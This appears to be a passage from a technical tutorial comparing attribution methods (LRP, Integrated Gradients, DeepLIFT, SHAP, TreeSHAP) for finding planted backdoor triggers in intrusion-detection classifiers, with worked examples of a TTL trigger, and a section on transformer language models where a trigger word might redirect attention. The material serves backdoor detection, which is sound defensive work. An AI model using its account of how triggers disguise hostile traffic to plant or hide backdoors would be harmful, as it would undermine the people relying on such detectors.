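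The objection is that picking the rule with the best test score fits the explanation to the test. Suppose an analyst wants the trigger's contribution in the worked network to match the drop in score when t is reset, which is 4. The γ rule gives exactly 4 with γ = 0.2. For a triggered flow with a duration of 2 instead of 1, resetting t lowers the score by 6, but the same γ gives 4.05. The basic rule gives exactly 6 here, although it failed the first comparison.

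Published values of γ vary widely. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) used 0.25 for most of the image networks they studied and 0.05 for the convolutional layers of one family. Lee and Millan Arias used 130 for the convolutional layer of an image transformer and 0.001 for its linear layers. Nishankar and colleagues note that relevance is conserved for every value of γ, so conservation is not a basis for choosing one.

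The tests can also be misleading. On the image networks that Nishankar and colleagues examined, a widely used faithfulness score was indistinguishable from noise for every method, because masking part of an image barely changed the prediction. Another popular test checks whether the most relevant pixel lies on the object. On data sets with large, centred objects, a fixed bell-shaped map that ignores the image got the maximum score. Anyone who tunes a rule on one planted trigger should therefore test it on triggers of a different kind.

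### Attention and layer normalisation

The rules above do not cover two operations in transformers, attention and layer normalisation. A transformer represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token's new list is a weighted average of lists called values, one from every token. The layer computes the weights by comparing tokens with one another and applying a softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two varying quantities. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a token's list and divides by the list's standard deviation, which also depends on the input.

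Gradient × input breaks conservation in both cases. For the product 3 × 4 = 12, it gives 12 to each factor, so the total is 24 instead of 12. When the input is divided by a quantity that grows with it, the total is too small. For example, dividing the pair (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a first output of 0.6, but gradient × input assigns +0.384 and −0.384 to the two inputs, which sum to 0. The sum is 0 whenever doubling all the inputs leaves the output unchanged. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a single untreated normalisation layer can cancel a token's entire relevance without an error message.

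Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compare the main remedies in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. One is a rule set that Ali and colleagues published in 2022, now known as CP-LRP. It treats the standard deviation and the attention weights as constants. In the example with length 5, the first input would then receive the full 0.6. In an attention layer, all relevance flows to the values, and none reaches the comparison that produced the weights.

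AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, gives half of a product's relevance to each factor, so if 3 × 4 has a relevance of 12, the 3 and the 4 each receive 6. The attention weights therefore receive relevance too, which AttnLRP passes back through the softmax with gradient × input. This step does not conserve relevance, because a softmax outputs equal positive weights even when all its inputs are 0, much as a bias would. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, the AttnLRP treatment of the softmax retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for CP-LRP. But it located the object better on one image transformer.

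The difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP could matter a great deal for finding triggers. A trigger word might work by drawing attention away from the words that reveal an attack. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it would not credit the trigger for changing them, whereas AttnLRP could.

Special rules for passing relevance back beat plain gradients. Lee and Millan Arias repeated their blurring test on an image transformer, using 1,000 images. AttnLRP and their own software, which skipped the softmax, both scored 1.46, while gradient × input scored −0.003, about the same as a random ranking.

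Arras and colleagues used grammar to check explanations of language models. They collected about 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and computed which words contributed to the difference between the two forms' scores. The right answer should depend on the verb's subject, which they identified with a parser. The table gives the share of correctly predicted cases in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

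| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8% | 77.5% | 29.2% | 8.0% |
| BERT large | 56.0% | 64.1% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% | 32.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 37.7% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models consist of similar components. An analyst who chose a rule by testing one model family could easily choose the wrong one for another. The test also assumes that a model relies on the subject whenever it gets the verb right, though the model may be able to infer the verb from other words in the sentence.

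Lee and Millan Arias report higher figures for models that answer a question by marking a span of text. The most relevant token was inside the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This is an easier target because the model's output is a position in the text.

### Disagreement with leaving one input out

The most direct check on a contribution is to remove one input, run the model again and record the change in the score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares this method, called leave-one-out, with LRP. The two agree exactly in a linear model without a constant term, but they often disagree in a transformer.

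One problem with AttnLRP is that its result can depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. consider the function x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, splitting each product's relevance equally between its two factors gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in either order, because removing any one of them reduces the output to 0.

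To test whether this matters in a trained model, You and colleagues built two small attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but did their multiplications in a different order. AttnLRP's explanations of the two networks correlated at only 0.79. The explanations had almost no correlation with leave-one-out (0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other).

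The same study then examined BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. You et al. masked one token at a time and correlated the changes in the score with the tokens' relevance. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains short review excerpts, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. They suspect that words in longer texts overlap more in meaning, which would make removing a single token less informative. When they switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP one layer at a time, most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. They attribute the improvement largely to CP-LRP skipping the softmax, whose local slope poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

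A deletion test on the same SST excerpts favored AttnLRP over CP-LRP, whereas the comparison with leave-one-out had favored CP-LRP. You et al. removed tokens cumulatively, in order of relevance, and measured how well each ranking separated important tokens from unimportant ones. AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79, and a ranking by leave-one-out 0.78.

Leave-one-out also has faults. If a review contains two words that are each enough to make it positive, removing either one may barely change the classifier's output. Masking a word may also produce text unlike anything in the training data, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Their correlations cover all tokens, most of them unimportant, so LRP could still find a single word that determines the classification even when the correlation is low.

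You et al. consider leave-one-out to require too much computation for large models, because it needs one extra run per input. This is hardly a problem for a flow record with a few dozen features. An intrusion analyst can therefore reset any feature that LRP highlights and see whether the classification changes, but must first choose a value to represent the feature as missing, such as a substitute for the TTL.

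## Measuring contributions against a reference input

To test a feature by resetting it, an analyst needs a value to reset it to. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values extend this choice to the whole record. The analyst picks a reference input r, such as an ordinary flow, and the method divides the difference between the two scores among the features. For a record x, completeness then means

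φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = s(x) − s(r)

The biases receive no contribution because they are the same for both inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient × input also has a reference, which is implicitly all zeros. Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues see it as an advantage of active paths that they need no outside approximation such as SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. But active paths still depend on which value of each feature is represented as zero.

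### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from an objection to plain gradients. If a record and its reference differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature should get some credit. The gradient gives it none if the score has levelled off at the record. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the record:

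φⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xⱼ(r + α(x − r)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the record. In the worked network, the triggered record is (t, d, b) = (1, 1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0, 0), so the points on the line between them are (α, α, α). The sum inside h₁ is 4α − 2, so h₁ switches on at α = 1/2. The slope for t is 0 on the first half of the line and 6 on the second, which averages 3. The slope for d changes from −1 to +1 and averages 0, and the slope for b is −2 throughout. The contributions 3, 0 and −2 add up to 1, which is the record's score of 2 minus the reference's score of 1.

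Averaging also handles the saturated trigger, whose slope was 0 at the record. That network has only one feature, so by completeness the feature's contribution is the full rise of 4. Contributions also depend less on the encoding. The worked network's trigger contributes 3 under all three encodings that gave 6, 0 and 198 with gradient × input, provided the analyst encodes the reference the same way as the record.

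A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at points along the line. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the integral. The analyst can use completeness to check whether there are enough points. With only five, at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, h₁ is on at just two of them. The trigger's contribution comes out as 2.4, and the contributions sum to 0.2 instead of 1, which shows that more points are needed.

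### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT replaces the integral with a single comparison. It runs the network on the record and on the reference, and notes how much each unit's output changed. Under its Rescale rule, each unit gets a multiplier, the change in its output divided by the change in the sum inside it:

m = (a − a⁰) / (z − z⁰)

The superscript 0 marks values at the reference. A backward pass then combines weights and multipliers as backpropagation combines weights and slopes. Multiplying the result for feature j by xⱼ − rⱼ gives that feature's contribution. In the worked network, the sum inside h₁ goes from −2 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ½. The trigger's contribution is 3 × ½ × 2 = 3, and the contributions of d and b are again 0 and −2.

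The two methods agree here because the network has one hidden layer. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, the sum inside each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so the unit's average slope equals its multiplier. This no longer holds exactly in deeper networks, but Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients, especially for simple models.

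DeepLIFT also avoids a jump in contributions that gradient × input produces at a unit's threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a ReLU with a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, gradient × input assigns it a contribution of 0. When the input is just above 10, it assigns about 10 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is barely above 0. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT assigns the input only the small increase in output.

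Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are equal whenever x₂ is not negative. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both because it depends only on the function's gradients. Two training runs could therefore produce equally dangerous backdoors with different DeepLIFT contributions.

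DeepLIFT can also lose completeness when a network multiplies units by one another, as some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, but DeepLIFT assigns each input a contribution of 1, for a total of 2.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For a classifier, the features are the members. Start at the reference, change the features to the record's values one at a time, and note how much each change moves the score. The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect over all possible orders. If v(S) is the score when the features in the set S have the record's values and the others have the reference's, then

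φⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S without feature j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

In the worked network, the three features can be changed from the reference (0, 0, 0) to the record (1, 1, 1) in six orders, and each feature's contribution is the average change in score when it is set. Setting t raises the score by 2 if d is still 0 and by 4 if d is already 1. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so t's contribution is 3. Setting d lowers the score by 1 if t is still 0 and raises it by 1 if t is already 1, so d's contribution is 0. Setting b always lowers the score by 2, so its contribution is −2. Every order starts at the reference's score and ends at the record's, so the contributions must add up to the difference between the two scores, which is the completeness property.

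Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to single predictions. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because a flow record with 40 features has 2⁴⁰ possible feature sets, more than a trillion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general problem is NP-hard. One can instead estimate the values by sampling random feature orders, which takes n model runs per order, or by using Kernel SHAP, which runs a regression on sampled feature sets. Kernel SHAP builds on LIME, which fits a linear model around one record but does not by itself guarantee completeness.

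In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) report how long these methods took to explain one prediction by a neural network that classified traffic. DeepLIFT averaged 0.01 milliseconds, Integrated Gradients 0.7, SHAP 65 and LIME 92. The researchers do not state the hardware, so only the ratios are informative. At 65 milliseconds each, explaining a million benign predictions with SHAP would take about 18 hours.

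### When the methods disagree

The three methods gave the same contributions for the network in the worked example partly by coincidence. If the triggered flow has a duration of 2 instead of 1, the Shapley values no longer match the contributions from the other two methods.

| Record (t, d, b) | Method | t | d | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | All three | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 1) | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 3.6 | 0.4 | −2 | 2 |
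| (1, 2, 1) | Shapley values | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Attribution methods differ in how they assign credit for effects that need more than one feature. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's independent effect from the effect it has only in combination with others. In the paper's example, a network recognises a study room with the formula 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). If all three are present, the book alone contributes 3 and the combination adds 2. Shapley values divide the 2 equally among the three objects, so the book gets 3.67 and the desk and lamp get 0.67 each. Removing one object at a time gives the book 5 and the others 2 each, because it counts the combined effect three times.

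Deng and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature all of its own effect, divide each combined effect only among the features involved, and leave no effect unassigned. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all meet these conditions, but they can still divide a combined effect differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with a reference of zeros and the record x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the reference to the record. Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective".

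A backdoor that requires two features at once could behave like this function. Integrated Gradients might then identify only one of them, and an analyst could not reproduce the trigger from that feature alone. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule has the same weakness, so Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately and gives each feature a contribution of ½ for this function.

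Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle the choice with axioms. They argued that only gradients averaged along some path satisfy a short list of axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values also treat such features alike, but they average over many paths. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four new results that each single out Integrated Gradients under a different set of axioms. An analyst who rejects one of the axioms can still reasonably choose Shapley values.

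### Decision trees

Many intrusion detectors are ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests or XGBoost models. A tree's output is constant except at its thresholds, where it jumps, so gradients can't measure how much each feature contributes.

The simplest alternative follows the record's decision path from the root of the tree to a leaf. Each node stores the average output of the training records that reach it. At each split on the path, the tested feature's contribution is the change in this average from the node to the next one. The contributions add up to the leaf's output minus the root's average. An ensemble's contributions are the sums over its trees, or the averages in a random forest.

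Decision-path contributions depend on the order of the splits. Suppose a tree uses two yes-or-no features, a trigger t and a low packet count q, and all four combinations are equally common. It outputs 8 if both are present and 0 otherwise. For an input with both, if the tree tests q first, the average output rises from 2 to 4 to 8, so q gets 2 and t gets 4. If it tests t first, t gets 2 and q gets 4, although both trees make the same predictions.

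Suppose the trigger t also adds 2 by itself, so the output is 10 with both features, 2 with only t and 0 otherwise. Because t is now the stronger feature, training would normally put it at the root. The average output then goes from 3 at the root to 6 after the split on t and 10 after the split on q, so t gets 3. That is less than the 4 it got in the tree that tested q first, even though the trigger now has a larger effect.

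Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) call this behaviour inconsistent in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* and argue that it casts doubt on any comparison between features. Shapley values avoid this inconsistency. If we average the effect of absent features over the four combinations, t gets a Shapley value of 3 in the first model and 4 in the second, whatever the order of the splits.

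Lundberg and colleagues also developed TreeSHAP, a fast way to calculate exact SHAP values for trees. Whether a record reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested on the way there, so the calculation can follow the tree instead of listing every set of features, which makes it exponentially faster. An earlier paper on the method, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), describes its integration into XGBoost. In the timings by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, SHAP took 0.1 milliseconds per explanation for an XGBoost model and 65 milliseconds for the neural network.

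### Choosing a reference for traffic data

Changing the reference often changes the contributions more than changing the method does. For the triggered record (1, 1, 1), which scores 2, all three methods give the same contributions in each row of this table.

| Reference (t, d, b) | Its score | t | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| The same attack without the trigger (0, 1, 1) | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
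| A flow on the threshold (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| A harmless flow with the trigger (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The second row suits an analyst who wants to know why this attack passed and an otherwise identical one without the trigger did not. It assigns the whole contribution, 4, to the trigger because nothing else changed. But only someone who already knows the trigger can construct that reference. The first row compares the attack with an empty flow, and the byte count then counts as evidence against the benign label. The last reference contains the trigger too, so the trigger's contribution is zero.

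Zero is a natural reference for some images. Shrikumar and colleagues used it for handwritten digits because the background pixels are 0. A flow record has no such background. If preprocessing scales each feature to the range from 0 to 1, an all-zero record has the lowest value of every feature. Preprocessing also often gives each protocol its own column, with a 1 for the protocol used and a 0 for the others, so an all-zero record has no protocol.

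The average record avoids extreme values but may not resemble any real flow either. If half the machines send with a TTL of 64 and half with 128, the average is 96. The average record's score can also be far from the average score. In the worked network, the flows (0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) both score 1, while their average, (0, 2, 0), scores −1. Some methods therefore calculate contributions against many references and average the results. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two such methods. Expected Gradients extends Integrated Gradients, and DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT. In both, the contributions add up to the score of the record being explained minus the average score of the references.

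By drawing references from benign traffic, an analyst can examine what distinguishes a flow from harmless ones. In a poisoned data set, however, some flows labelled benign are attacks that carry the trigger. If one reference in a hundred carries it, the trigger's average contribution falls by only about 1%. But an analyst who uses a single reference and happens to pick a triggered flow gets the result in the last row of the table.

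A near-threshold reference is a training record whose score is close to 0, so the contributions add up to roughly the score of the flow being explained. The analyst then learns which features moved that flow away from the decision boundary. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a near-zero output for a similar reason, but their outputs lie between 0 and 1. For the benign class, an output near 0 on that scale means clearly malicious traffic. Such traffic is a good reference for a trigger search because it resembles an attack without the trigger more closely than a borderline flow does.

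### Queries about impossible traffic

Computing Shapley values requires scores for inputs that mix feature values from the record and the reference. Suppose every packet in the record arrived with a TTL of 66 and every packet in the reference with 64. One mixture then has a TTL_min of 66 and a TTL_max of 64, which no flow can have. The classifier still scores this mixture, and the score enters the average even though training never constrained it.

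Integrated Gradients avoids this error because if TTL_max is at least as large as TTL_min at both ends of a straight line, it is at every point between them. But halfway from a TCP flow to a UDP flow, the protocol columns describe a flow that is half TCP and half UDP. A feature that should be the product of two others can also have the wrong value. If the reference has 2 packets averaging 50 bytes (100 bytes in total) and the record has 10 packets averaging 100 bytes (1,000 in total), the midpoint has 6 packets averaging 75 bytes. These should total 450 bytes, but the midpoint's total is 550. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the record and the reference, both of which can be real flows.

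LIME has the same difficulty as Shapley values if it varies each feature independently, because the records it generates may break the rules of network traffic. An analyst can repair these records, but repairing one feature may mean changing others. The effect attributed to that feature then includes the effects of changing the others.

### Correlated features

When features are related, it is also unclear which of them a contribution should be assigned to. For example, if TTL_min and TTL_max are equal in all real flows, three classifiers could compute the same score from them using different formulas. In this example, both features are 1 in the record and 0 in the reference.

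| Formula | TTL_min | TTL_max |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × TTL_max | 0 | 4 |
| 2 × TTL_min + 2 × TTL_max | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × TTL_max − 6 × TTL_min | −6 | 10 |

No test on real flows could distinguish these classifiers. In the second, the trigger's effect is split between the two features, so each contribution understates it. In the third, the contribution of TTL_max exaggerates the effect. The contributions of closely related features add up to 4 in every case, so an analyst should look at the TTL fields as a group.

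The Shapley values described so far fill in absent features from the reference without regard to the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey call this the marginal or interventional approach. The conditional approach instead uses the average score of records that match the present features. Knowing TTL_min then reveals TTL_max, so both features get 2 under all three formulas. This avoids impossible mixtures, but TTL_min gets half the credit in the first classifier even though the formula does not include it. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent. The conditional approach also requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is hard with dozens of features.

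### An audit of four traffic data sets

El-Mahmoud and colleagues examined how following the rules of network traffic affects explanation methods. They trained a neural network, a random forest and an XGBoost model on four public data sets for intrusion detection (NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018). The rules require, for example, that the longest packet is at least as long as the average one and that flags specific to TCP are 0 for other protocols.

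The opening theorem concerns two classifiers that respond identically to every query about rule-abiding records. An explanation method that makes only such queries must return the same explanation for both. In the proof, the first query is the same for both classifiers, so the responses are the same, so the next query is the same, and so on to the end. Conversely, if the response to a single rule-breaking query can change the explanation, agreement on rule-abiding records does not guarantee identical explanations.

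The responses in the theorem include gradients, so for Integrated Gradients it is not enough that two functions have matching scores. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give the functions f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v, which agree wherever v = 0 but have different gradients there. The three TTL formulas above differ in the same way. The theorem also does not establish that an explanation that follows the rules is correct, because a method that always returned zeros would satisfy the theorem.

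For the experiments, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared a standard version of each method with a "protocol-aware" one.

| Method | Standard version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random variations of the record | Picks a protocol at random from the training data, draws discrete values from records with that protocol, then repairs each variation |
| SHAP | Ordinary background records | Benign background records, with repair only in Kernel SHAP |
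| Integrated Gradients | Zero reference | Near-threshold training record, with discrete features changed in whole steps |
| DeepLIFT | Zero reference | Near-threshold training record |

LIME varies the input at random, so its explanations were repeated to measure how much the sets of top-ranked features overlapped, where 1 means identical sets. The table shows the change from the standard version to the protocol-aware one.

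| Data set | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

In the six settings where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable, the average overlap fell to 0.575 with the protocol-aware version. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this drop, but a perfect score cannot rise, and in the other six settings the average rose from 0.31 to 0.58. The results show that repeatability depends heavily on how LIME generates its variations, and that an explanation can look perfectly stable for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. They do not show that valid queries make LIME less repeatable in general. The protocol-aware version changed both the sampling and the repair,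 so the experiment cannot separate their effects. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also did not measure how often the standard version broke the rules.

A test of faithfulness gave similarly unstable results. The test replaced top-ranked features with average values and correlated the drop in score with the size of the contributions. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of the twelve settings, including all four with the neural network. These average values can also create impossible flows, so the test is open to the same criticism as the explanations.

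They then compared the feature rankings of 12 configurations, each a combination of classifier and explanation method, on 10,000 records per data set. The average rank correlation over all 66 pairs was between 0.256 and 0.309, depending on the data set. Part of this disagreement may be legitimate, because many pairs explain different classifiers, which may rely on different features. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed when they explained the same neural network on NSL-KDD, with a rank correlation of −0.137.

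Agreement averaged 0.366 among the protocol-aware configurations and 0.217 among the standard ones. The protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.971 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but both explained the same network and used the same rule for choosing a reference, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave out the random seeds, data splits and several settings, so nobody can rerun the audit exactly or calculate the uncertainty of its averages.

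None of the classifiers had a planted backdoor. The closest experiment altered traffic records with a standard attack that shifts features in the direction that increases the classifier's error. It then repaired the altered records and checked whether the explanations ranked the altered features highly. The overlap between the top-ranked feature and the altered ones was 0.064 for standard LIME, 0.152 for protocol-aware LIME and 0 for standard SHAP. These figures may understate how well the methods would find a trigger in a single TTL field, because the attack usually spreads small changes over many features, while the trigger would concentrate its effect in one.

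## From contributions to a suspect feature

A contribution explains one prediction, but an intrusion detector may make millions of them. To find a trigger, an analyst has to compare many explanations and look for a group of flows that the classifier accepts for the same unusual reason. Høyheim and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Run the classifier on a set of flows and keep only the benign predictions.
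2. Calculate the contribution of every feature to each of these predictions. This gives a table with one row per flow and one column per feature.
3. Reduce each row to a few numbers with kernel PCA, using a cosine kernel.
4. Group similar rows with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN.
5. Treat the largest cluster as normal. For each other cluster, calculate every feature's average contribution, subtract the feature's average in the largest cluster and square the result. Then sort the features from the largest squared difference to the smallest.
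6. Inspect the original values of the top features for suspicious patterns, such as one value that occurs in every flow of the cluster.

A computer can do the first five steps, but the last needs someone who knows network traffic. Høyheim and colleagues chose kernel PCA and HDBSCAN because both worked well in their experiments, and they expect other tools could replace them.

### Why only benign predictions

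An attacker plants the trigger to get hostile traffic classified as benign, so every attack that succeeds this way is among the benign predictions. The malicious predictions contain only false alarms, attacks without the trigger, and flows on which the trigger failed.

Including both classes would also split the flows in a way unrelated to backdoors. The clearest split would be between flows that look harmless and flows that look hostile, and the top-ranked features would be those the detector is supposed to use. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Ensuring medical AI safety* when they searched medical classifiers for spurious correlations. They limited their main search to images from the melanoma class because the clusters might otherwise have represented the classes instead of different reasons for predicting the same class.

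### Comparing and grouping explanations

Cosine similarity compares two flows by the angle between their rows of contributions, φ and ψ:

cos(φ, ψ) = Σφⱼψⱼ / (‖φ‖ × ‖ψ‖)

Here ‖φ‖ is the length of the row, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two rows have the same proportions, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. Dividing by the lengths places every row on a sphere of radius 1 (*Pairwise metrics, Affinities and Kernels*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn). Two flows therefore count as identical if every contribution in one is three times the corresponding contribution in the other.

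This suits a trigger search because one dominant contribution largely determines the direction of a row. If TTL_max contributes 6 and everything else contributes little, the row points almost straight along the TTL_max axis, whatever the rest of the traffic looks like. But when a feature has a large contribution in all flows, the same property makes triggered and ordinary flows hard to tell apart. In an earlier example, a network that read TTL_max without rescaling gave it a contribution of 192 in an ordinary flow and 198 in a triggered one. If the other features contribute only a few points each way, the two rows have a cosine similarity above 0.99. Subtracting each feature's average before training avoids this.

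Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions reduces a long row to a few coordinates. Kernel PCA does the same but starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of rows. With a cosine kernel, it is equivalent to scaling every row to length 1 and applying ordinary PCA. For a million flows, this avoids computing a table with a trillion entries.

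HDBSCAN then looks for dense groups of points. It links points that lie within a certain distance of each other, repeats this for many distances, and keeps the groups that are most stable as the distance changes. The user doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.HDBSCAN*, the user sets a minimum cluster size, and points in smaller groups receive the label −1 for noise. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) recommends the algorithm for exploring unfamiliar data because it has few settings and makes few assumptions about how the data are distributed.

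### A worked ranking

The contributions in this table are invented. The classifier predicts that all eight flows are benign, but flows 6 to 8 are attacks that carry a TTL_max trigger of 66.

| Flow | Packets | Duration | Port | TTL_max | Original value of TTL_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 64 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 63 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 64 |
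| 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 64 |
| 6 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 66 |
| 7 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 6.2 | 66 |
| 8 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 66 |

The cosine similarity is 0.89 between flows 1 and 2, 0.80 between flows 6 and 7, and −0.11 between flows 1 and 6. If the clustering separates flows 1 to 5 from flows 6 to 8, the larger cluster serves as the benchmark.

| Feature | Average, flows 1–5 | Average, flows 6–8 | Difference | Squared difference |
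|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL_max | 0.1 | 6.1 | +6.0 | 36.00 |
| Packets | 1.6 | −1.5 | −3.1 | 9.61 |
| Port | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| Duration | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

TTL_max ranks first, and its original value is 66 in all three flows of the smaller cluster. The packet count ranks second, but because it counts as evidence of an attack in these flows. Squaring hides the sign of each difference, so an analyst should also keep the signed differences. Here they show that every feature except TTL_max contributes more evidence of an attack in flows 6 to 8 than in the others, as one would expect of attacks that a trigger has disguised.

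A ranking over all benign predictions would miss this trigger if it were rare. If only 1% of those predictions resembled flows 6 to 8 and the rest resembled flows 1 to 5, the port would come first by average absolute contribution, with 1.99, and TTL_max last, with 0.16.

Averaging can also hide ordinary differences between cases. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a network that recognises one ship by its wheelhouse, another by its sails and a third by its bow. Averaging the explanations highlights only the centre of the image. According to *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, global explanation methods usually cannot identify individual defects in a model's decisions. Clustering the explanations before averaging them keeps a small group's pattern from being lost in the overall average.

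### Size and uniformity

To be suspicious, a feature must contribute a large and nearly constant amount across the flows in a cluster. Suppose another cluster consists of file transfers, in which the byte count contributes 1, 4 and 13. The average is 6, so if the byte count contributes 0 in the normal cluster, its squared difference is 36, the same as for the trigger. But its contribution varies with the amount of data, whereas the trigger contributes between 6.0 and 6.2 each time. TTL_max also contributes a nearly constant amount in flows 1 to 5, but at about 0.1 it has almost no influence on the score.

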